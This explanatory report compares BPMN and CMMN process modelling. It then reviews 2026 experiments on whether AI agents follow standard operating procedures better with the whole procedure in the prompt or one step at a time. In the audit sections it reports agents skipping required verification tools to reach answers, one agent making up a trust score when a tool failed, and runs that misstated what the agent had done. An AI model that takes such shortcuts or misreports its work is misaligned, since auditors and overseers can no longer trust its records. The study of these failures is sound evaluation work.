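Camunda's alternative relies mainly on event sub-processes. An event sub-process is a box inside a larger process, with no arrow leading into it. It starts when a particular event occurs, and the designer chooses whether it interrupts the main work. Deehan's *CMMN Patterns Made Easily with BPMN* uses an event sub-process to replace a discretionary task. A user triggers the event, which starts the optional work while the main process continues.

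The diagram takes up more space but shows the trigger, even when the symbol is collapsed. Where CMMN uses a sentry to wait for two final checks, the BPMN version uses an ordinary parallel gateway. Deehan also uses BPMN to redraw a medical case from an academic paper and finds the result clearer, but admits that this is subjective. Deehan concedes that the CMMN symbol for a single optional task is simpler and easier to understand.

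The two versions differ in Deehan's example because the CMMN task can happen only once, while the BPMN event can trigger the work repeatedly. The refund company would also need to choose its event carefully. If the event that starts a fraud referral does not interrupt the main process, the clerk can pay the customer while the fraud team is still investigating.

BPMN also has the ad-hoc sub-process, in which the designer puts a group of tasks in a box marked with a tilde (~) and can leave out the arrows between them. Workers choose which tasks to do, in what order and how often, until a completion condition is met. The refund company could put V, E and F in such a box, with the condition "a verdict has been entered", and follow it with a gateway, P and N. The fixed part stays easy to read, and no payment can start until the sub-process is complete.

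The completion condition can still be met without an identity check. If each task can happen at most once, there are 16 ways through the box, including doing nothing, and 5 of them leave out the check. In all 5, a clerk could meet the condition by entering a verdict straight away. The company could prevent this by moving the identity check (V) in front of the box or by adding "identity verified" to the condition. A reader would notice the moved task more easily, because a condition, like the rule in a sentry, may not appear in the diagram.

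### The argument for using both standards

Flowable, another vendor of process software, supports both BPMN and CMMN and treats them as complementary. Its *Introducing the Case Management Model and Notation standard* recommends using CMMN for what people can do in a situation and BPMN for how they do it. Often, a CMMN case starts BPMN processes as needed. The refund claim could be a case with optional investigations, and "pay and notify" could be a fixed process that the case starts after approval.

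This arrangement resembles the hybrids that practitioners preferred in the Declare workshop. It also lets software check the payment process for soundness, though not the rules that decide when the case starts that process. Flowable answers the objection that BPMN can do everything by saying that a programmer could also write everything in assembler, a very low-level programming language. It says models exist to make a solution easy to share and change.

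That reply depends on people being able to read the models. In its introduction, Flowable presents a small sample case, asks readers whether they can work out what will happen when it starts, and leaves the answer to a later post. This is a teaching exercise, but it concerns the same difficulty Camunda's trainees had. Flowable's interest is also the opposite of Camunda's, since it benefits when customers want both standards.

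Zensen and Küster (2018), who were independent of the two vendors, modelled industrial processes for releasing components in both notations in *A Comparison of Flexible BPMN and CMMN in Practice*, focusing particularly on BPMN's ad-hoc sub-process. They found that BPMN offers some flexibility and that CMMN has several benefits but also drawbacks, and they wrote guidelines for choosing between the two.

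Their findings on CMMN, quoted in Bule and Polančič's review, are more specific. Milestones show the progress of a case well, and discretionary elements make optional work stand out. But people who know flowcharts find CMMN especially hard to follow, and the flow is hard to understand when the designer leaves out sentries and connecting lines. This supports Camunda's account of the learning problem. It also suggests that some of the difficulty comes from habits readers bring from BPMN. A comparison among experienced BPMN users cannot separate the effect of those habits from faults in CMMN itself.

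Bule and Polančič reviewed 43 publications, selected from 942 search results, that addressed CMMN's strengths, weaknesses, extensions or practical use. Many of these favoured combining CMMN with BPMN. They found much less about practical use than about theory, and concluded that CMMN was still not in general use for unstructured processes about a decade after its release. Google searches for "BPMN" outnumbered those for "CMMN" by about 20 to 1, which roughly indicates interest but not the number of users.

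The review excluded reports published outside the academic literature, so experiences like Camunda's did not count towards its findings, but the academic studies described similar problems with following the flow of a model. One of these studies rated CMMN as less complex than an early version of BPMN. Models can therefore be hard to predict even when the notation has few symbols, because the designer puts more of the behaviour into rules.

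The studies also criticised how CMMN represents data and roles, both of which FLOWer relied on to control its flexibility. The case file can hold any kind of information, but the standard gives little guidance on how to structure it. A designer can assign a role to a human task, but the diagram has no symbol for the role. A manager who reviews only the diagram therefore cannot see whether a payment task belongs to a clerk, a supervisor or an AI agent.

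## Giving an agent its procedure one step at a time

An organisation that wants to hand work to an AI agent may have no formal process model for it, only a standard operating procedure (SOP), the written instructions its staff follow. The usual approach is to put the whole SOP in the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before it starts. Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs* lists this as one way to run an SOP with an agent. With this approach, nothing outside the model stops it from skipping or reordering steps, so the agent has more planning freedom than the SOP's author probably intended.

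Schabert and Peters compared this with a stricter method, in which a server holds the SOP and releases one step at a time. They ran 15,475 trials in July and August 2026, with four models and 13 kinds of business task.

### SOP-Bench

The tasks came from *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by Amazon researchers. It provides written procedures for work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and detecting abuse of referral bonuses. For each task, the agent receives the data of one case and a set of mock tools that return stored results, and must give a final answer. A program compares this answer with the correct one, and the task success rate is the share of correct answers.

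Difficulty varies a lot between domains. In the benchmark's own tests, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the best combination of model and agent design scored 100% on patient registration but only 58% on "know your business", which involves verifying business customers.

The procedures in *SOP-Bench* imitate industrial SOPs and may be tidier than real ones. The paper's first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) described them as generated by a language model under human supervision. The 2026 version says experts wrote the first drafts and a model refined them.

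### The server's loop

Schabert and Peters first rewrote the SOPs to make them more exact. They used the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY as the internet standard RFC 2119 defines them, and added tool names, decision thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. Both methods used the same rewritten text.

The server communicates with the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. With the refund company's procedure, the loop would work like this:

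1. The agent calls a tool named run_sop, and the server returns the first instruction, to verify the customer's identity.
2. The agent calls the identity-checking tool and reads the result.
3. The agent calls run_sop again and reports its findings in a field called step_output. The server returns the second instruction.
4. The agent and server repeat this until the agent has reported on the last step.

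The agent remembers the earlier steps but can't see the later ones. This resembles context tunnelling, the problem that case handling tried to solve for office workers, except that the agent is missing later instructions rather than data. Other servers are less strict. *sop-mcp*, a public package on PyPI that uses the same commands, lets an agent read the whole SOP before it begins.

### Raw and grounded accuracy

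To measure process adherence, Schabert and Peters list the tools each task should need and calculate what share of them the agent called. A run counts as adherent if the agent called at least half. They chose this lenient threshold because some procedures branch or end early, so a correct run may not need every tool.

Raw accuracy is the share of all runs that reach a correct answer. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that reach a correct answer while following the SOP. The difference is the share of runs that reach a correct answer without following the SOP, which Schabert and Peters call ungrounded.

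These measures can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models. It handled the same 90 "know your business" tasks with each method.

| | Whole SOP in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71 | 54 |
| Correct answers from non-adherent runs | 34 | 0 |
| Correct answers from adherent runs | 37 | 54 |
| Raw accuracy | 79% (71/90) | 60% (54/90) |
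| Grounded accuracy | 41% (37/90) | 60% (54/90) |

Raw accuracy fell by 19 percentage points and grounded accuracy rose by 19. A company that only needs correct answers would keep the SOP in the prompt, while one that must prove it checked each customer would prefer separate steps.

For all four models, 31% to 49% of the correct answers in this domain were ungrounded when the SOP was in the prompt. Schabert and Peters describe these as answers reached without calling a single verification tool, but their measure also includes any run that called fewer than half of the expected tools.

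The trade-off was worse for DeepSeek V3.2 in the same domain. Its correct answers fell from 73 to 35, and correct answers from runs that followed the procedure fell slightly, from 37 to 35. Giving it one step at a time eliminated the correct answers it had reached through shortcuts but did not increase the number it reached by following the procedure.

Clearer instructions can also lead a model to take shortcuts. In a preliminary test with the SOP in the prompt, the rewriting raised DeepSeek's raw accuracy from 61% to 83% across 12 domains. But the share of its correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the model could now infer some answers from the rules without calling the tools.

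### Results for the four models

All four models are open-weight (anyone can download their trained parameters), and Ministral 3 8B is much smaller than the other three. The table covers 12 domains and leaves out video annotation, which has too many branches for the adherence measure to work. In each pair, the first figure is for when the model had the whole SOP in its prompt, and the second is for when it received one step at a time.

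| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Ungrounded answers, share of trials | Grounded accuracy | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
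| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 2.3% → 0.2% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose and ungrounded answers nearly disappeared for every model, and all these changes were statistically significant. Ministral's grounded accuracy rose by 6.5 points, while the three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of raw accuracy.

Only 2.3 points of Ministral's gain came from higher raw accuracy, and that rise could be chance. The other 4.2 points match the fall in ungrounded answers, so most of the gain consists of answers for which the model now does the required work. Schabert and Peters think the small model could carry out each step but had trouble reconstructing the whole procedure from a long prompt.

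Among adherent runs, accuracy fell for every model. Schabert and Peters attribute this to a change in the mix of cases, since difficult cases that the agent used to abandon now count as adherent, but that can't fully explain GLM 5's result. Adding difficult cases to the adherent group cannot reduce the number of correct answers in it, yet GLM 5's grounded accuracy fell by a statistically significant 2.9 points. Working step by step therefore seems to have made some of its answers worse. However, the loss becomes a gain of 0.8 points if the average weights each domain equally.

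The gains in path consistency were significant only for DeepSeek and GLM 5. The agents attempted each task once per method, so this measure compares different cases in the same domain and does not show whether an agent would repeat its path on the same case. Some variation is also correct, as in customer service, where different complaints need different steps. In dangerous goods classification, which follows a straight sequence, GLM 5 went from six distinct paths to one.

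### Procedures that branch

The effect varied widely between domains. Grounded accuracy, averaged over the four models, rose by 39.8 points in detecting traffic spoofing (a form of fraud) and by 13.3 in patient registration. In both domains, agents given the full SOP had often failed to follow it. GLM 5 went from 48% to 100% on patient registration.

The largest losses were in procedures with many branches, such as video classification, which lost 21.6 points. SOP-Bench has two versions of the referral abuse procedure, so simple and complex rules for similar work can be roughly compared. The loss was 6.4 points on the simpler version, which has three tools and three possible outcomes, and 14.0 points on the harder one, which has six tools and seven outcomes. Some domains had as few as 30 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

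Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the agent's inability to look ahead. Suppose step 2 of the refund SOP is to collect a receipt, and step 4 also requires a serial number for claims above €500. An agent with the whole SOP can ask the customer for both at once, but an agent that sees only step 2 ends the conversation once it has the receipt and finds out at step 4 that it also needs the serial number.

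The server also did not use the results of earlier steps to choose a branch, which Schabert and Peters leave to future work. The agent still had to work out which parts of an instruction applied to its case, and it had to do this while seeing less of the procedure.

### How much the design guarantees

Some of the improvement follows from the method itself. The server sends each instruction only after the agent reports on the previous one, so the agent cannot read the whole SOP and skip to an answer. It could still report a step it had not carried out, so the design encouraged tool calls but did not ensure them. The models mostly did call the tools.

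The adherence measure is also lenient. It checks only the names of the tools the agent called, and ignores their order, the values the agent passed to them and what it did with the results. If the refund SOP expects four tools, a run in which the agent pays and notifies the customer without verifying anyone or collecting evidence still counts as adherent, because the agent called half of the expected tools.

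Adherence still rises with the threshold set anywhere between 30% and 70%. When every expected tool is required, it falls for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. Schabert and Peters do not treat this stricter test as reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. The step-by-step method looked worse when they derived such lists from correct runs with the full SOP, and better when they derived them from correct step-by-step runs. The experiment therefore can't settle whether separate steps lead the larger models to do more complete work, but it does show that these models rarely leave out most of the work when given separate steps.

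Two features of the experiment may have favoured the server. With each step, the server gave extra advice that agents with the full SOP did not receive, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. The researchers also corrected the SOPs using records from step-by-step runs on the tasks they later used for the evaluation, so they mainly fixed faults that this method exposed. Because the server combined shorter instructions, enforced order and extra advice, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

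### A stricter score in customer support

Another experiment, in *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), used a score that does count order and values. It tested agents in 703 simulated customer conversations about loans, online shopping and telecommunications. A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of correct values that the agent passed to the tools.

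One agent had the whole SOP in its prompt. The other received one task at a time from an orchestrator, software outside the language model that tracks progress and determines the next step. Unlike the server in the first experiment, this orchestrator read the tool results and selected the branch.

| Model | Whole SOP | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
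| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

GPT-4o-mini with the orchestrator outscored GPT-4o without it, which fits the finding that external control helps weaker models most. Llama 3.3 gained much less, so the method does not help every weak model to the same degree.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing when the customer supplied all the information and the tools worked (0.871 against 0.873). Its score rose from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer left out required information. The correct response in these cases was to stop before any step that depended on the missing result, but agents with the full SOP often carried on.

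The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may need less help. The scoring also favours the orchestrator, because the "correct" sequence of calls comes from the same graph that the orchestrator enforces. Still, the results make it less likely that the gains in adherence depend entirely on a lenient measure. They also suggest that a server might avoid some of the losses on branching procedures by choosing the branch itself. However, Balaji and colleagues did not test that feature separately, and their orchestrator also hid tools that the current task did not need, which can itself affect performance. Nandi and colleagues found that removing 20 irrelevant tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on video annotation from 20.8% to 37%.

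### Following a faulty procedure

An agent that follows instructions closely will also follow bad ones. In a pilot run of the customer service SOP, Schabert and Peters found that giving agents one step at a time lowered accuracy by 14 points. The records showed that agents were escalating complaints that were already resolved, because the SOP put the escalation question first. A second AI agent read the records and corrected the order of the questions in under a minute, which cut the loss to 4 points.

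A faulty tool was harder to detect from the scores. The researchers excluded one SOP-Bench domain, warehouse package inspection, because its barcode checker decided whether a barcode matched by testing whether the purchase order number was even. The checker's results differed from the benchmark's correct answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on it could score at most 58.7%.

DeepSeek scored 45% when it worked step by step and used the tool. With the whole SOP in its prompt, it scored 57%, because it skipped the inspection and read the match from a column in the task data instead of using the tool. In a real warehouse, this shortcut might have avoided the broken tool's errors on some packages, but it would also have hidden the fault from whoever could repair it. A soundness check would not have detected either problem, because each procedure could run to its end.

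### The cost of separate steps

Working step by step cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. The model has to process the growing conversation again at every step. Prompt caching, which stores the repeated text between calls, would reduce the extra cost, but the researchers did not use it.

They suggest that the small model could be an economical choice, because Ministral's cost per grounded answer was about 3.5 times lower than Kimi's when both worked step by step. But a company could also give Kimi the whole SOP, which costs $0.021 per task and achieves 85.5% grounded accuracy, compared with $0.010 and 67.5% for Ministral with separate steps. Saving about a cent per task is unlikely to make up for 18 more failures per hundred tasks.

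### What an auditor can learn from the steps

For the larger models, the main reason to give steps one at a time despite the drawbacks is to have evidence that the agent did each one. Some checks are required even when the agent could reach the right answer without them. Schabert's *The Reinvention Problem* gives the example of an agent that should look up an entry in a reference system but instead recognises a familiar pattern and declares the entry valid. The answer may be right, but it may be wrong if the reference data has changed since the model was trained, and nobody would know that the agent had skipped the lookup.

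With a step record, an auditor who knows refunds but not machine learning can go directly to the identity check and see what the agent reported there. If a refund goes wrong, the auditor can find the first step with a wrong result, as the researchers did with the customer service SOP.

The full-SOP method still gives an auditor logs of tool calls, which Schabert and Peters used to measure adherence for both methods. The step record also links each call to the instruction it was supposed to fulfil and the conclusion the agent drew. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that developers could make an agent with the full SOP write similar reports.

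The agent writes the step record itself, so the record can contain false statements, like the records that the printers filled in after finishing their jobs. In tests for the first version of SOP-Bench, Nandi and colleagues saw an agent make up a user's trust score when the tool that calculates it failed. In a step record, the invented number would look like any other result. The server may not detect it either, because the public package on PyPI accepts each report without storing or processing it. An auditor therefore also needs the tool log to confirm that the call succeeded and returned the reported value.

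Even together, the two records can omit what the agent told the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked whether agents on τ-bench followed the rules, described them correctly, reported tool results accurately, had done what they claimed, respected customers' wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one of these checks. GPT-5 judged the runs, so some verdicts may be wrong, but the failure rates are high enough to justify keeping the conversation along with the log.

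None of these records shows how the model reached a judgement such as "receipt genuine". If the auditor asks the model to explain its reasoning, the answer is another statement by the model, which Schabert distinguishes from a verified account of what the model did. The auditor can establish that the agent retrieved the receipt and compared its number with the shop's sales data, but would have to examine the receipt to find out whether it was genuine.

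## Who should choose the next step: two experiments that disagree

When a procedure branches, an agent can read the whole procedure and choose the next step itself, or an orchestrator can hold the procedure and move the case along. Two experiments from 2026 compared these options and had opposite results. Orchestration made agents more reliable on every workflow at a Canadian bank, but in a test of LangGraph, the agent framework mentioned earlier, it made the same model fail more often on every workflow.

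### The bank's design

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that BMO Financial Group is evaluating in an internal pilot. Before any case runs, a language model turns the written policy into a graph. Each node covers one task and contains only the tools and the part of the policy that the task needs. Software checks the graph, people review it, and the bank freezes it.

In the refund process, a node called "assess evidence" might contain the rules about receipts and a tool for looking up sales. The agent in that node must return one of the answers the graph allows, such as "valid" or "unfounded", along with its evidence. A program called the coordinator checks the answer's format, saves the answer in shared memory and follows the matching arrow. The agent still judges the receipt, but it cannot pay the customer after answering "unfounded".

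Luo and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that had the complete policy and managed the whole case. Both used the same model, evidence and underlying agent software. The tests covered the referral abuse procedure from SOP-Bench, two customer service domains from the τ²-bench benchmark, and two of the bank's own workflows. One of these, Smart Dispute, handles disputed card payments, and the other checks payslips for fraud.

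### When the customer holds some of the controls

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the τ-bench customer service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the problem while following a written policy. In the Telecom domain, the customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming in the company's database, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone. The agent has to tell the customer what to do, find out what happened and decide what to try next.

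GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer than when it controlled all the tools itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

Telecom scores only the final state, such as whether the phone has service again, so an agent that repairs the connection without identifying the customer still passes. Some failures are also not the agent's fault. When Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 6% of Telecom conversations and 12% of Retail ones.

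### From one success to three

Luo and colleagues ran each case three times. They report Pass^1, the average success rate of a single run, and the stricter Pass^3, which requires all three runs to succeed. The measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which contrasts it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but a company cannot handle a customer's refund three times and keep the best result.

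If c out of n runs succeed on a task, the task's Pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With three runs and k = 3, a task scores 1 if every run succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Two agents with the same Pass^1 can have very different Pass^3 scores. Suppose both have a Pass^1 of 50%:

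- If the first agent has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, its expected Pass^3 is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).
- If the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its Pass^3 is 50%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone with the whole Telecom policy, fell between these extremes, with a Pass^1 of 50% and a Pass^3 of 25%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides Pass^3 by Pass^1 to measure how repeatable an agent's successes are. Haiku's ratio rose from 0.5 alone to 0.8 with STAGE (72.5% divided by 90.8%).

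On the same tasks, STAGE raised Amazon Nova 2 Lite's Pass^1 only from 60.8% to 72.5%, but more than doubled its Pass^3, from 27.5% to 57.5%. A comparison of single runs would have missed most of the gain in Pass^3.

### Eighteen comparisons

The bank tested four inexpensive models on the public benchmarks: Haiku 4.5, Nova 2 Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 26B. It also tested the first three on its own workflows, where pass^3 rose in all 18 pairs of workflow and model.

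| Workflow | Nodes (decisions) | Pass^3, one agent with whole policy | Pass^3, STAGE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 6 (0) | 73.0–88.0% | 88.5–95.5% | 7.5–16.0 |
| Retail | 5 (1) | 27.5–60.0% | 65.0–72.5% | 10.0–45.0 |
| Telecom | 13 (2) | 25.0–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% | 30.0–60.0 |
| Smart Dispute | 26 (9) | 24.0–54.0% | 70.0–96.0% | 42.0–66.0 |
| Payslip fraud | 25 (5) | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% | 35.3–64.7 |

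The gains were smallest on referral abuse, a fixed sequence of steps with no branches to choose between. However, the single agent already did well there, which left less room for improvement.

On long Smart Dispute cases, the single agent often reached the right outcome without doing all the required work. It avoided forbidden actions and ended correctly in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. But when Luo and colleagues also required every necessary operation, each after its prerequisites, its success rate was 0% for all three models. STAGE passed this stricter test in 70% to 91% of runs. For a bank that must show it investigated a dispute properly, this gap is a stronger argument for orchestration than the Pass^3 scores.

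Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the bank's workflows, because the policies and cases are private. The gains on Telecom are also large, and they are easier to check.

### Two features taken away one at a time

Luo and colleagues then removed one feature at a time while keeping the graph fixed. In one variant, each node received the complete policy, but the coordinator still controlled the route. In the other, each node kept its short instructions, but the model chose the next node. The table shows Pass^3 and includes the single agent for comparison.

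| Workflow and model | Single agent | Graph with whole policy in every node | Graph with model choosing next node | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Smart Dispute, Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |

Scores were 22.5 to 74 points lower than STAGE's when every node received the full policy, and 12 to 56 points lower when the model chose the next node. Both features matter, but their effects do not simply add together. With either feature alone, Luna did better than the single agent. Haiku did so only with both, so a company that fixes the route in code but sends the full policy with every step may gain little.

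The second variant let the model choose any node in the graph, including nodes with no arrow from its current position. In the refund process, for example, it could jump from collecting evidence straight to notifying the customer. Luo and colleagues did not test the milder option, used in the LangGraph experiment, of letting the model choose only among the permitted next steps.

### The same model with and without LangGraph

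*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. In the first, the agent had the entire flowchart in its system prompt and decided where it was in the procedure. In the second, LangGraph supplied the instructions for the current node and, at each decision point, made another call to the model to ask which arrow to follow.

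The procedures covered travel booking, technical support for the video-call program Zoom, and insurance claims. Another copy of Claude played the customer. The agents had no tools, so they could only say in the conversation that they had made a booking. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure.

Claude Sonnet also scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which version had produced them. One criterion was task success, which meant following the procedure through to a clear end. A task success score of 3 or less counted as a failure.

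| Procedure | Nodes | Failures, whole flowchart | Failures, LangGraph | Cost, whole flowchart | Cost, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The version with the whole flowchart also had higher average scores on all five criteria in all three procedures. It made fewer calls (an average of 10.0 per insurance conversation, compared with 17.3 with LangGraph), but each conversation cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much because every call included the full procedure.

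In one insurance conversation with a customer who had hit a deer, the LangGraph agent asked again for details the customer had already given and never reached a settlement. Dennis and colleagues attribute such loops to wrong choices at decision points. Even a model that picks the right arrow 95% of the time would get four choices in a row right only 81% of the time.

Another example from Dennis and colleagues is less convincing. They say the orchestrated agent lost information between nodes when it took a €2,600 budget for a trip to Spain as the total for four people instead of the amount per person. In the excerpt they print, however, the customer said the budget was per person only after the agent had made this mistake.

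### What a second judge changed

Claude might give higher scores to text that another copy of Claude wrote freely. To test for this, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. The whole flowchart did significantly better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and LangGraph in none. The large difference in how natural the conversations sounded almost disappeared, which suggests that bias in Claude's scoring had inflated it.

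The direction of the main result therefore holds, but the failure rates depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 gave the LangGraph travel conversations an average of 4.69 for task success. If 24% of them had scored 3 or less, the average could have been at most 4.52 (0.76 × 5 + 0.24 × 3). An average of 4.69 means that at most about 16% failed. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 6% for the version with the whole flowchart, so LangGraph may still have failed more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

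### How the branch was chosen

The graph systems in both experiments are called orchestration, but they choose the next step differently. In STAGE, the agent finishes a defined task and returns a defined answer, and code looks up the next step for that answer. In the LangGraph version, a separate call picks the condition that seems to fit the conversation best. Dennis and colleagues report that several conditions sometimes fitted at once, and that a misreading could send the conversation down a default branch.

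The STAGE tests support the idea that this routing caused some of the LangGraph failures, since reliability fell whenever the model controlled the route. They don't prove it, because the model in those tests could jump anywhere in the graph. A direct test would rerun the travel and insurance procedures with code choosing the arrow based on a defined answer from the model. Even then, the model could answer wrongly at a decision point, and the code would follow that answer.

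A companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to suspect the particular orchestrator design. It reports a test of the same travel procedure with Qwen 2.5 3B, a far smaller model, under a different orchestrator. That system failed in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet under LangGraph, so orchestration does not have to produce a failure rate of 24%. The smaller model's average task success was lower (3.93 against 4.17), so it usually completed the procedure but seldom did so perfectly. The paper does not describe the second orchestrator's routing in enough detail to show what made the difference.

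### How much of the procedure each step shows

The two teams also disagree about how much context to give the model at each node. Dennis and colleagues argue that a model which sees one node at a time loses track of the conversation as a whole, but Luo and colleagues found that showing each node the whole policy made results much worse.

Both results could be correct for the tasks tested. A travel agent who knows that the next steps need dates and a budget can ask for them together, just as the refund agent could ask for a receipt and serial number at once. An agent checking one payslip deduction may gain nothing from seeing the rules for another. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

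Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, come closer to isolating the effect of context. They converted procedures into programs and tested them on SOPBench, a different benchmark from SOP-Bench despite the name. The model saw either the whole program, only the active part, or the active part followed by the whole program. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success across seven domains was as follows:

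| What the model saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 88.2% |
| Active part first, then whole program | 91.0% |
| Active part only | 92.9% |

More than half of the improvement came from guiding the model to the current step and putting that step first, with the rest of the procedure still visible. Hiding the rest added a little more. This favours short instructions for a capable model, but the effect is far smaller than in STAGE. The result also suggests that a model may not need to see the entire procedure to follow it well, at least when it has tools and a record of its position.

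### Whether weaker models need more help

Dennis and colleagues suggest that weaker models might benefit from orchestration even if Claude Sonnet did not. This could explain why the bank's inexpensive models improved so much. It also fits the results of Balaji and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini gained more from an orchestrator than GPT-4o did.

Yu and colleagues found the reverse. Their two strong models improved across the seven domains when they were given only the active part of the program, while their two weak models got worse. On banking tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 75.2% to 48.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 68.8% to 54.4%. Giving Qwen the whole program again raised its rate only to 55.2%, so lack of context was not its main problem.

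In Yu and colleagues' system, the model selects the branches itself and reports when it enters and leaves each part of the program. The software tracks these reports but doesn't block a wrong action. In STAGE and in Balaji and colleagues' orchestrator, code handles the route instead. Orchestration may therefore help a weak model when it reduces the model's work, but harm it when it adds instructions to follow. No experiment has yet tested this by running both kinds of system on the same weak models and tasks.

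Whether model strength explains the original disagreement also remains untested. Luo and colleagues did not try their graph with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Dennis and colleagues did not try their LangGraph system with Haiku.

### A test with GPT 5.4

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is the closest test to either experiment. It used GPT 5.4, a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, on τ²-bench. A second copy of the model follows the conversation, works out where the agent is in a policy graph and advises the agent on the next step. Code stores the position between turns. The agent can ignore the advice, but the software intercepts the agent's first unauthorised change to the customer's account in each turn.

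The table shows Pass^4, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four of four runs.

| What guided the agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text in its prompt | 46% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Policy graph in its own prompt | 48% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Second model with policy text | 52% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Second model with policy graph | 62% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

On Telecom, giving the agent the graph helped only slightly, while having a second model track the agent's position in the graph more than doubled the original score. This supports the bank's result with a model the bank did not test. It also shows that a model can do the routing well, so LangGraph's failures can't be explained just by its use of a model call. Kang and colleagues' tracker may have worked better because it stores its last position and accepts facts about eligibility only when a tool result confirms them.

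The Retail result is less certain. The gain was 15 points on 40 tasks but only about 2 points on a larger set of 114 (59.6% to 61.4%). On the larger Telecom set, the score still rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. STAGE's Pass^3 scores on Retail and Telecom all come in steps of 2.5 points, which is consistent with the 40-task sets, so its smaller Retail gains also need testing on more tasks.

Kang and colleagues also tried the tracker with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only on Airline. Pass^4 rose from 72% to 78%, a gain of 6 points compared with 16 for GPT 5.4. Sonnet 4.6, a successor to the model that did well without LangGraph, thus needed the tracker less, although its gain may also have been smaller because it started from a higher score. None of these experiments included the strongest models available by late 2026.

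### Better instructions or better control

In the LangGraph experiment, both versions worked from the same flowchart. In the bank's experiment, only the orchestrated system used the graph, which Claude Opus 4.8 had drafted and people had reviewed, while the single agent received the original policy. Some of STAGE's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions that a stronger model had helped write.

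Yu and colleagues found that replacing the benchmark's prose with the full text of the compiled program raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on banking tasks from 70.4% to 86.4%. Showing only the active part of the program raised it further, to 92.8%. Most of the improvement came from better instructions, with no orchestrator involved.

Other results suggest the opposite. Barres and colleagues gave agents a more detailed, workflow-style Telecom policy and saw only a slight improvement in ordinary conversations. In Kang and colleagues' test, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered its Retail score by 22.5 points. To find out how much the graph's wording contributed in STAGE, Luo and colleagues would need to give the single agent the text of the reviewed graph.

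### Different tasks and different scores

The experiments also measured success differently. The bank experiment checked whether a case ended correctly, while the insurance experiment used Claude Sonnet to rate how well a conversation went. An insurance agent could skip a coverage check, guide the customer pleasantly to a settlement and still score highly. The agent had no tools, so no log would show the missing check. STAGE might also look worse to a judge who disliked repeated questions, but Luo and colleagues did not rate its conversations.

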